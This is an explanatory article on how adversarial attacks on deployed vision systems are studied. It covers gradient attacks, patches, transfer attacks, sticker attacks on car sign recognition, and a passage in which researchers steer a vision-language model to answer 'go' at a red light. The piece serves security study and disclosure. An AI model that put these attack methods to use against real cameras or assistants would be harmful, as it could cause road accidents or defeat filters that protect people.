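# How adversarial vulnerabilities of deployed AI vision systems are studied and disclosed

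## What is an adversarial weakness in a deployed vision system?

An adversarial weakness in a computer vision system is a property that lets someone cause chosen or harmful errors by controlling the system's visual input. Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. Cars use it to detect road signs, banks to compare a customer's face with an identity document, and websites to screen uploaded pictures. Vision-language models take images and text together, such as a photograph and a question about it, and answer in text. The best-known way to exploit an adversarial weakness is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it, often while it looks normal to a person. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep image models have this weakness. They still disagree with many vendors, and with each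 other, about how much it matters in a deployed product, and much of that disagreement is about what counts as a successful attack.

### Why many tiny changes add up

An image classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the list has 150,528 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. For each possible label, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit", the simplest classifier multiplies every value by a weight fixed during training and adds the products to get a score. It chooses the label with the highest score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities using exponentials, so a label that scores 5 points higher than another is about 150 times as probable.

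Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, which is eight steps on the brightness scale and hard to notice in a photograph. This limit is the perturbation budget, usually written ε. The attacker raises a value by the full 8/255 where its weight is positive and lowers it by as much where the weight is negative, so that every change pushes the score the same way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that the score then grows by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of values. With an average weight of 0.01 that makes

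(8/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 47.

A single value contributes about 0.0003 to this total. The weight of 0.01 is an illustration, but the total generally grows with n. A grey 28 by 28 picture of a handwritten digit has 784 values, so the same budget and weights would move its score by only 0.25.

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the changes mostly cancel, and with all weights at 0.01 the typical shift is about 0.12 instead of 47. In experiments on handwritten digits, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that 51% of digits were still classified correctly under noise so strong that people could hardly read them, while chosen distortions about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a classifier that distinguished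 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. Digits stay legible at that budget because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank.

Deep networks, the models behind most current computer vision, stack many layers of such sums with a simple non-linear step between them, so no single list of weights links the pixels to the score. The attacker instead uses the gradient, which gives, for each input value, the rate at which the model's error grows as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure developers already use to train the network, computes this gradient efficiently. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. With an ε of only 0.007, this single step, called the fast gradient sign method, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, gave to a photograph.

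Their explanation, that deep networks behave almost linearly around any given image, is probably too simple. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by measuring where a network's response bends along a straight path away from an image, and found significantly more bends in the attack direction than in a random one. So the sum above shows why an input with many dimensions gives an attacker so much room, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable. Theorists are still working on the rest. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concludes that the vulnerability in its title affects most networks of the design that long dominated image recognition.

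### The attack as an optimisation problem

Put generally, an attack is a search under a constraint. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker wants the change δ that achieves

max L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ in S.

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the network's trained parameters, which the attacker cannot alter. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from y. S is the set of permitted changes δ, for instance all those that alter no pixel value by more than 8/255. Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label they wanted and looked for the smallest change that would produce it, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

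The standard method for the search is projected gradient descent, which repeats one step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixel values. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, plus or minus one. α is the step size, typically a fraction of the budget, such as 2/255. The projection Π moves any value that differs from the original image by more than 8/255 back to that limit. The loop then computes a new gradient, because in a deep network the best direction changes from step to step. As written, the step increases the loss to cause any error, which is an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and steps in the direction that decreases the loss.

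Such a search is not guaranteed to find the worst possible change, but in practice its starting point has little effect on the result. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and ended with nearly the same loss every time.

The same method works on vision-language models with small adjustments. In *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, NVIDIA researchers gave PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google, a picture of a red traffic light and the fixed question "should I stop or go?". Their loss was the score of the word "stop" minus the score of "go". After four steps "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8, but after twenty "go" led by 13.7 to 5.6, or odds of more than 3,000 to 1. They then targeted the word "eject" and got that as well. The wrong answer from a vision-language model can therefore be a word that the application's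 designers never planned for, whereas a conventional classifier can only pick a wrong label from its own list.

### Patches

All of this assumes control over every pixel, which is realistic for an uploaded file and unrealistic for a street. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on subtlety and let the attacker change one region of the scene as much as he or she likes. The result, an adversarial patch, is a printed pattern that people can see but that means nothing to them. They looked for the patch p that achieves

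max E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ],

where ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. E is an average over random images, locations and transformations. Because the search rewards only patterns that work on average, the finished patch does not depend on one background or one camera angle. In their demonstration a network labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the fruit, it answered "toaster" with 99%. Brown and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the classification task itself: a photograph may show several things but gets one label, so training favours whatever stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object.

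NVIDIA's researchers also made a patch for their traffic light without the averaging. They judged that it would probably fail as a physical sticker, because its placement would have to be exact to the pixel.

### What the attacker knows, and why attacks transfer

Whether any of these methods threatens a given product depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats a threat model as necessary for scientific work, because without one, often no experiment could refute a claim that a system is secure.

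In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including the parameters needed to calculate gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the design but not the parameters. NIST describes white-box attacks as a worst-case test that rests on very strong assumptions, and black-box attacks as more practical. Outsiders have only black-box access to most commercial systems.

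One way to attack a model without access to its internals is to query it. If the product returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and observing how the scores change. If it returns only the final label, the attacker can use repeated queries to trace the boundary between two labels. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many are easy to send to an open web service, but a car that returns no answers can't be attacked this way.

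The other method, the transfer attack, needs no queries. The attacker creates an adversarial example using a model they hold, called the surrogate, and then uses it on the closed model. This works, which was perhaps the strangest of the early findings. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits against one small network and tested them on another with fewer units per layer, which had made no mistakes on the undistorted images. The second network misclassified 20.3% of the altered digits, but none when they applied stronger random noise instead. Success rates between other pairs of models ranged from 2% to 87%, so transfer was far from dependable in these early tests.

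Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this transfer between models to similarity. Models trained for the same task learn similar functions, and many directions of perturbation work, so a perturbation that fools one model often fools another. In their tests, when a deep network and a much simpler one both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Consistent with this explanation, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) described a single faint pattern that changes the label of most photographs and carries over from one network to others. Attackers can improve their chances by preparing an example on several surrogate models at once. Brown and colleagues designed a patch using four networks and tested it on a fifth. It worked, but it had to be larger than in the white-box case, and against a commercial phone app it had some effect only when it filled a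 significant part of the picture.

### What it is not

A snow-covered sign or an unusual camera angle can produce the same wrong label as an attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) classifies such shifts in the data under non-adversarial robustness. Accidental conditions, like the coin-toss noise above, are mostly harmless, while an attacker looks for the rare combination that does harm. A low error rate on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from attack. EU law also separates the two kinds of failure. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which carries the AI Act's rule on the robustness of high-risk systems, paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 covers attacks, including adversarial examples.

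A deepfake that deceives a newspaper reader involves no adversarial weakness, because the victim is a person. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) exclude deepfakes from the security of machine learning because they count them as a use of machine learning for attack. The distinction is less clear when someone presents the same deepfake to an automated face check. NIST counts that as evasion, and it fits the definition of an adversarial weakness used here, although nobody has computed a perturbation.

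In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters, so the finished model carries the fault. An adversarial example leaves the model unchanged, and the attacker needs to control only the inputs to the finished model. A backdoor attack combines the two, because the attacker plants a trigger during training and later shows it to the deployed model.

An adversarial weakness differs from an ordinary software bug, such as a flaw in the code that opens image files that lets an attacker take over the server with a malformed picture. NIST leaves such attacks to conventional cybersecurity. A programmer can fix the bug by correcting the faulty line. An adversarial example works even though all the code runs as intended. The fault is spread over millions of trained parameters, so it is much harder to say how to repair it.

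### From spam filters to stop signs

The idea is older than deep learning. NIST traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) also dates the field to 2004, although it is commonly believed to have begun in 2014. In 2013 the target shifted to deep networks that classify images. Szegedy and colleagues altered a handful of photographs too slightly for people to notice, and AlexNet, the network that had set off the deep learning boom, labelled all of them "ostrich". Szegedy's group also coined the term "adversarial example". A separate group around Battista Biggio found a similar gradient method the same year, and in December 2014 the fast gradient sign method reduced the computation enough for anyone to try an attack.

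*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the first physical attack, in 2016; they printed altered images and showed that a classifier still misread them through a phone camera. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) optimised a pattern over photographs of stop signs at many distances and angles, confined it to patches that resemble graffiti, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign then caused the intended misreading in 100% of laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They had built the classifiers themselves, and the classifiers worked on images already cropped to the sign. A detector also has to find the sign in the whole scene, and Lu and colleagues reported in October 2017, in *Standard detectors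 aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, that the detectors they tested were not fooled. But two groups demonstrated physical attacks on camera detectors in 2018, according to *SoK*, a review of 53 papers on self-driving software by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022).

### Model level and system level

Neither side in that exchange had tested whether a car would fail to stop. In a product the model is one link in a chain:

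camera or upload → preprocessing → model → decision rules → action

The camera may be too coarse to register a faint pattern. Preprocessing crops, resizes or compresses the image before it reaches the model. Rules then turn the model's output into a decision. In a car, these include a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame, and a planner. The system acts, for example by braking, only after these steps. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that some inputs never reach the model because a simpler filter deals with them first.

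An attack succeeds at model level when the model's output is wrong in the way the attacker intended, for example when the detector misses the sign in one frame. It succeeds at system level when the whole product does what the attacker wanted, for example when the car crosses the stop line. Shen and colleagues describe two gaps that an attacker must bridge. The pixel changes that would fool the model must be achievable by physical means such as stickers or light, and the model's error must still change what the product does after the rest of the system has processed it.

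The second gap can be wide. If a sticker hides a stop sign from the model in 90% of frames, that does not mean nine in ten cars will drive through. With a camera that records 30 frames a second, the chance of hiding the sign for a full second would be about 4% if each frame were independent. The true chance is higher, because real misses come in clusters and trackers usually need more than one detection.

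Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that fool a detector also make a car run a stop sign. They printed stop signs from published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four detectors found the sign at each distance. Then they fed those rates into a driving simulator with tracking, planning and control. Across five pairings of attack and detector, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that have the intended effect) was about 45% against the detectors alone and zero against the full driving system. The simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, because the sign was still detected early enough for the car to stop. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and in one typical pairing the detector found the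 altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, early enough for the tracker to register it.

An attack's measured success also depends heavily on how success is defined. In the results of Wang and colleagues, the best attack scored 71.2%, the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over all distances. But this detector could not find even a clean sign from beyond about 20 metres. Based on the rates they list, its average miss rate without any attack was about 66%, so the stickers added roughly five percentage points.

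Stickers can still be a threat to cars. The same team redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances where the car must decide whether to stop, which the earlier attacks had not been optimised for, and the rate of stop sign violations in simulation rose by around 70%. Commercial cars present further obstacles to attackers. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) identifies one of these, the cars' memory for signs they have already detected, as a likely reason why attacks on them succeed less often than expected.

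The difference between fooling the model and fooling the whole system also varies by product. A car processes hundreds of images of the same sign, while an upload filter that blocks any picture scoring above a threshold evaluates each file only once, and the attacker controls every pixel. If no person reviews the filter's decisions, fooling the model is nearly the same as fooling the system.

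## How much research do these weaknesses get, compared with how widely the systems are used?

Researchers now post around 240 papers a month on adversarial examples and related attacks, but only a small share test systems that people can buy or use. Deployment is harder to count because every industry measures it differently.

### Counting the papers

The best-known count comes from Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, who kept a list of all the adversarial-example papers on the preprint server arXiv. Carlini (2018), a reading guide for newcomers last updated in November 2019, put the list at more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, in which a Japanese research group announced a continuation. The list therefore grew by at most about 180 papers a month over nearly six years. The continuation gained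 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about 240 a month. Interest has not collapsed, though some of the increase may come from the way the new list selects papers.

The Waseda group trained a text classifier on Carlini's entries. It gives extra weight to words that are frequent in one paper and rare in most others, and uses the weighted words to score each paper from 0 to 100%. Every new paper that scores at least 40% goes on the list. In a test on papers not used for training, an entry from Carlini's list outscored a paper from outside it 99.8% of the time. This mostly shows that the classifier can separate the field from unrelated work, and borderline papers still get in. For example, an August 2026 paper that scored 73% is about using machine learning to detect SQL injection, an old way of breaking into databases through web forms.

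Both lists also include work on text and audio, so neither total is a count of vision research. The titles give a rough idea of the mix. Of the 226 papers Waseda University lists for August 2026, 40 scored 90% or more. About 15 of those 40 name images, cameras or vision models in the title. At least eight are clearly about something else, such as malware, network intrusion or financial fraud, and the rest can't be classified by title alone. Papers on chatbots become more common further down the ranking. If only a quarter of all the entries concerned vision, that would still be about 700 papers a year.

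The same group keeps another list, on the security of physical AI systems. It goes back to 2013 and sorts papers by target, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and other physical machines. Its subject is closer to products, but it covers all kinds of attacks and defences, including many that don't involve a camera. Research on attacking drones also may not have used a commercially available drone.

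### How many papers test a product?

Apruzzese and colleagues went through the 2019, 2020 and 2021 proceedings of four leading security conferences and found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. In 2019, these made up 23 of the conferences' 435 papers, or about 5%. Of the 88 papers, 63% used images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where attackers have an obvious motive.

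Only 20% of the papers, or about 18 in three years, included experiments on real systems. Even that overstates the share, because it counts papers that tested a very popular open model, such as the object detector YOLO, outside any product. Nearly 80% of all the papers attacked a single model without building any of the steps that surround it in practice, and this share barely changed from year to year.

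None of the papers in the sample tested what Apruzzese and colleagues call an invisible system, whose workings ordinary users cannot readily observe, such as the filters a social network applies to uploaded posts. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute this to limited access, because non-disclosure agreements typically protect such systems. The gap still matters because model-level results should carry over unusually well to an upload filter that acts without human review.

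Researchers continued to test models in isolation after 2021. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion attacks, observes that most major security conferences still have at least a few papers that attack an application while assuming direct and unrestricted access to its model. It argues that such access would often point to a bigger problem than the adversarial weakness, such as weak passwords or a lack of monitoring. This seems right for a model on a company's own servers, but it is less convincing for a model that ships inside the product. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, who found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all, which means an attacker could get full access to one of those models by downloading the app.

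A newer and much broader count covers vehicles. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) searched three databases for papers from January 2017 to January 2024 whose title, abstract or keywords included a word for each of "autonomous", "vehicle" and "attack". They wanted papers in which an attack on a deep learning model made the vehicle itself fail, for example by crashing, leaving the road or stopping for no reason.

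| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Database search | 9,748 |
| Keep selected journals and conferences | 1,125 |
| Read titles | 83 |
| Read abstracts | 30 |
| Add papers linked by citations | 50 |
| Read in full | 21 |

The search terms also match papers on hacked radio links and faked satellite positions, and the biggest cut removed papers because of where they had appeared, so the drop from 9,748 to 21 doesn't show how many attacks worked. In the more informative last step, the reviewers dropped more than half of the 50 papers that had looked relevant from their titles and abstracts. Some covered attacks on sensor hardware that didn't involve a deep learning model. Others tested the attack only on a dataset or on video from a car with a human driver, or reported the model's errors but not what the vehicle then did.

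In about a dozen of the remaining 21 papers, the attacker places, paints or projects something that a camera films, such as a patch made to look like dirt on the road or a billboard that makes the car steer wrongly. The others mostly use malware, tampered training data or interference with lidar, the laser scanner that many self-driving vehicles use to measure distance. Not all 21 papers test a real vehicle, because a system-level failure can also happen in a simulator.

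A more recent review, *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), also identifies limited real-world testing as one of the main gaps. It covers 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025 on attacks against the perception of self-driving vehicles. Most of the studies attack one sensor at a time, although manufacturers increasingly combine cameras with lidar and radar. Only a few examine the step that merges the sensors' results. Part of this research therefore concerns a simpler design than the one the industry is moving towards. The review's own demonstration, which combines an infrared laser with false lidar signals, ran only in simulation.

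Some of the best-known attacks target road signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* lists six earlier works that used stickers or posters to hide or fake signs in the physical world, including the stop sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues and the redesigned attacks of Wang and colleagues. Only two of the six included a test on a commercial vehicle, and each used one model. The 2022 work did not identify its vehicle, and the 2024 work used a Tesla.

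This tally leaves out other kinds of attack. Nassi and colleagues, for example, got real cars to stop by projecting figures of people onto the road, and Apruzzese and colleagues praise this as an experiment most researchers could not carry out. Still, for seven years after the first of these sign attacks in 2017, the evidence on how commercial cars respond to such stickers and posters came from two vehicle models, one of them unnamed.

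### Has attention moved to language models?

Many researchers in the field believe that attention has shifted from image classifiers to large language models and other generative models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this shift in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, and they don't think it happened because the earlier problem was solved. Protecting a classifier against small pixel changes was meant to be the easy case, with a clear goal, a fixed limit on the size of the changes and a simple measure of success, yet it remains largely unsolved after a decade. Rando and colleagues expect even slower progress on language models, because there is no agreed limit on what an attacker may type and no formal definition of a harmful answer. Their paper is an argument by four specialists and doesn't include a count of publications.

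The available counts suggest the same trend but are hard to combine. In Apruzzese and colleagues' sample, the share of image papers fell from over 75% in 2019 to 50% in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The gains were mainly in audio, along with newer subjects such as games and graph data. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacks against language models and more than 200 on defences between 2023 and 2025. That is about 17 a month, far below the 240 a month on the Waseda list, which also includes work on language models. The two counts must use very different definitions, so we can't estimate vision's share by dividing one by the other.

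The share of image papers could also fall while their number grows. If the literature doubles and the share drops from 75% to 50%, the number of image papers grows by a third.

Some vision research has probably changed its target rather than stopped. At least a dozen titles on the Waseda list for August 2026 concern vision-language models or vision-language-action models, which extend them to robots by turning camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. At least three others concern the impersonation or misreading of faces, and one concerns chest X-rays. A paper on getting a chatbot to misbehave by showing it an altered picture belongs to both vision and language-model research, and counting it only as the latter overstates the decline in vision research.

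### How widely are the systems used?

Traffic sign recognition allows the closest comparison, because the products are easy to identify and the tests are few enough to list. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found that at least 13 offered sign recognition with a camera behind the windscreen. The other two, Chevrolet and Subaru, may have offered it too, since the survey recorded only direct evidence.

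According to sales figures in the same survey, those 13 brands sold about 10.7 million vehicles in the United States that year. Not all of these vehicles will have had the feature, so 10.7 million is an upper limit on how many of their new cars had it. The figure also excludes cars already on the road and cars in other countries. Since July 2024, all new cars in the European Union have had to include a system that warns of or limits speeding, and many of these systems use a camera to read speed limits from signs.

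Fully driverless vehicles are much rarer but depend far more on what their sensors detect. Khan and colleagues note that driverless taxis operate in several metropolitan areas and that companies also sell automated buses, trucks and delivery vehicles.

In other fields, the published numbers measure different things. A border agency may count the travellers whose faces it has compared with a passport photo, while a police force may count searches, each of which can compare a face with millions of others. The US Food and Drug Administration lists the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, most of them for radiology, but a listed device could be in use at one hospital or a thousand. Companies with a public AI assistant usually report how many people use it, which doesn't show how many of them upload pictures. These figures cannot be added together, and none of them measures how often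 an attacker could have gained from an error.

### Choosing a denominator

The ratio of papers to cars varies by a factor of 1,400 depending on which papers are counted, and cars may not be the right thing to count. Dividing 10.7 million cars by the 2,806 papers on the Waseda list gives one paper for every 3,800 cars. If only the two earlier tests on commercial vehicles count as research, the ratio is one for every 5.3 million.

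The share of deployed systems that researchers have tested is probably a better measure of research coverage than the number of papers per car. One careful test of a camera system applies to every car with the same hardware and software, whether the manufacturer has sold a thousand of them or a million. Higher sales make a test more important, but the number of tests needed depends on how many different systems are in use.

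*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested four vehicle models from leading brands and estimates that its results represent at least 33.2% of the commercial sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Most of the attacks failed on these vehicles. In the previous seven years of research on sign attacks, two vehicle tests covered at most 3.8% of those systems, though this figure is uncertain because one of the vehicles is unidentified. Test results may no longer hold after a manufacturer updates its system. Rando and colleagues describe the same difficulty with language models that companies update without notice.

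The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort. A new variant of an attack on a standard set of images counts as one paper, and so does a test campaign with several rented cars, which may take many times as much work. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 80% of the papers in their sample used benchmarks, which are fixed public datasets, for their experiments. There can therefore be many papers but very little work on products. Conversely, manufacturers could learn most of what they need to know from a few expensive studies.

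Companies also do their own testing, which they rarely publish, so a count of public papers leaves it out. A carmaker may have tried every published sticker attack on its cameras, or none, and outsiders can't tell which. Even public tests can omit details that matter to owners. The study of four vehicle models, for example, does not name the brands it tested. Without the companies' unpublished results, outsiders can't show whether the weakness is neglected or gets adequate attention.

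The largest difficulty is that the same error can cause very different amounts of harm. If a car only displays the speed limit on the dashboard, a sign hidden from the system leaves an icon missing, and the driver can still read the sign. Some vehicles, including Teslas, can react to signs automatically, so the same error may change the car's speed. Each counts as one car with sign recognition. AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), an overview from the country's AI safety institute, also separates harms by use: a medical AI that leaks its training data violates patients' privacy, while abnormal outputs in automated driving can cause accidents.

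Exposure also depends on how often an attacker can try and who is watching. A fraudster who fails a remote face check may be able to try again from home with another picture. Someone who wants a car to miss a road sign has to go there and put a sticker on it, which other drivers may notice. A small number of face checks that guard bank accounts could therefore deserve more research than millions of dashboard displays that show road signs.

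## Do laboratory attacks work on the cameras in cars and other products?

Some laboratory attacks work on commercial products, but success against a laboratory model is a poor predictor of which ones will. In the broadest test on commercial cars, attacks failed to hide the sign in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, and worked every time in the other two. Attacks that make a car detect a sign that isn't there have been much more successful. Work published in 2026 also interfered with commercial cameras without targeting a neural network.

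### Four cars on a parking roof

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* started with the three published hiding attacks that seemed most likely to work on a product. Each had already hidden a real sign from a model other than the one used to design the attack. The attacks date from 2018, 2019 and 2022, and the oldest is a later version of the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues. None of the three teams had released its code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. On the original surrogate models, two of the rebuilt attacks came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and the third succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with the published 60.5%.

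The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, here called C1 to C4, and tested them with a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They prepared each attack on two surrogate detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered versions of each sign, all made with stickers. C2 recognised both signs and the other cars recognised one each, so there were five pairings of car and sign to attack in six ways, or 30 combinations. The researchers ran each combination three times on sunny afternoons on the roof of a parking structure, driving towards the sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, the speed limit there.

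An attack counted as successful if the dashboard didn't show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. Every car's dashboard showed the unaltered signs in every run.

| Car | Sign | Remembers the sign after it disappears | Stickers that hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
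| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer to other models. The published rates also didn't predict which attack would do best. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, hid nothing from any of the four cars, although the paper introducing it reported success against a commercial vehicle. The attack with the lowest, 18.9%, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs.

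The 6.67% figure understates the risk to the owner of a C2, because an attacker who can first test stickers on a car of that model needs only one that works, and two did. Fooling whatever car comes along is much harder, because both of those stickers failed on C1.

Three runs per combination is also very few. A sticker that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that work occasionally. Testing each car already took more than two hours, and the researchers argue that the daylight would have changed during thirty runs per combination. They tested only a 25 mph speed limit, did not test at night, and recorded what the dashboard displayed, not whether the car braked. Stored map data can't explain the failures, because no map would include a sign just put up on a roof.

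### When one detection is enough

Part of the explanation may be that the cars store the signs they detect. The researchers showed a stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking drops a detection after about three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's location, however long that took. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

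It changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose a car has m separate moments on its approach at which it could register a sign, and an attack succeeds at each of them with probability p. A hiding attack must succeed at every moment, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. An attack that creates a false sign must succeed only once. If the moments are independent, the probabilities are

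hiding the sign throughout: pᵐ

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With ten moments, this gives:

| Success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |

Assuming independence is a simplification here, as it was for single video frames, so the true chance is higher than in the table for hiding a sign and lower for creating one.

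The number of moments depends on speed. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* sets m = d / (v · t), where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to memorise a detection. The experiments show only that t is no more than a second. If a car travelling at 30 mph has ten moments to detect a sign visible from 30 metres, t is about 0.22 seconds. At 5 mph, the speed used on the parking roof, the same car would have 60 moments, and an attack with 90% success at each would hide the sign only 0.2% of the time instead of 35%. By this reasoning, hiding a sign was harder in the slow test than it would be on a real road, because the attack had to keep working for much longer. This makes the two stickers that beat C2 more impressive.

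The researchers re-scored the three attacks using a version of the formula that lets p vary with distance. They printed the stickers, filmed them outdoors and assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph. Against the model it was designed for, the 2022 attack hid the stop sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Its average over all distances was 47.5%, which overstates how well it would work against a car that remembers signs it has already detected. Such a car would almost certainly register the sign in the middle of its approach, so the attack's success rate falls to 5.2%.

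In black-box tests on six other research models, the three attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of frames on average, which the formula converts to 12.6%. The rate measured on the cars was 6.67%, or two successes in 30 all-or-nothing results. A rate of 12.6% would mean about four successes, and that difference could easily be chance. Much of the gap between the original papers and the cars may therefore come from a stricter definition of success, and the carmakers' models may not be much harder to fool than the research models.

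But memory can't fully explain the results. C1 had no memory and resisted all six stickers, while C2 remembered stop signs and was the only car to miss one. The researchers can't say why C2's stop sign function was easier to fool than many research models, because they have no access to its software.

### False signs

The same memory helps an attacker who wants to create a false sign. The 2019 attack has one form that hides a stop sign and another that makes the detector see a false one. On the model the attack was designed for, hiding was about three times as successful as creating a false sign when counted frame by frame. With memory included, the false sign was more successful, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. On the six other models, the success rates were 64.2% for the false sign and 12.4% for hiding.

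These are calculations, but a later experiment on cars supports the same conclusion. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, to make images that look like logos or graffiti but are recognized as road signs. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against the sign recognition of two production vehicles from leading brands, across two sign types and several positions. Two of the researchers had also worked on the four-car study, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it is still the clearest evidence that a transfer attack can work reliably on more than one brand.

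A false sign counts as an attack only if people don't also take it for a sign, because anyone can fool both drivers and cars with a fake stop sign, even if the model has no flaw. Ma and colleagues showed volunteers the output of an earlier text-to-image method, and 68% identified it as a genuine traffic sign, often because the picture still contained the word "STOP" or a number.

How a car responds after detecting a false sign is less certain. Ma and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, where their images caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run. The older attacks they used for comparison never caused one, so a false sign doesn't automatically lead to braking, even in conditions that favour the attack.

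Nobody has yet worked out how a car's memory of the signs it has read affects attacks that turn one sign into another, such as a 25 speed limit into a 65. The result should depend on whether the car lets a later reading replace an earlier one. If it does, the attack has to work when the car is close to the sign; otherwise, it has to work when the car first detects the sign.

### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

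The sign attacks are meant to change what a neural network recognises. Other researchers have attacked an earlier stage, where the camera measures distance or assembles the image.

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Its software looks for the same point in both images and measures how far the point has shifted from one to the other. Nearby objects shift more. The distance is

Z = f · B / s

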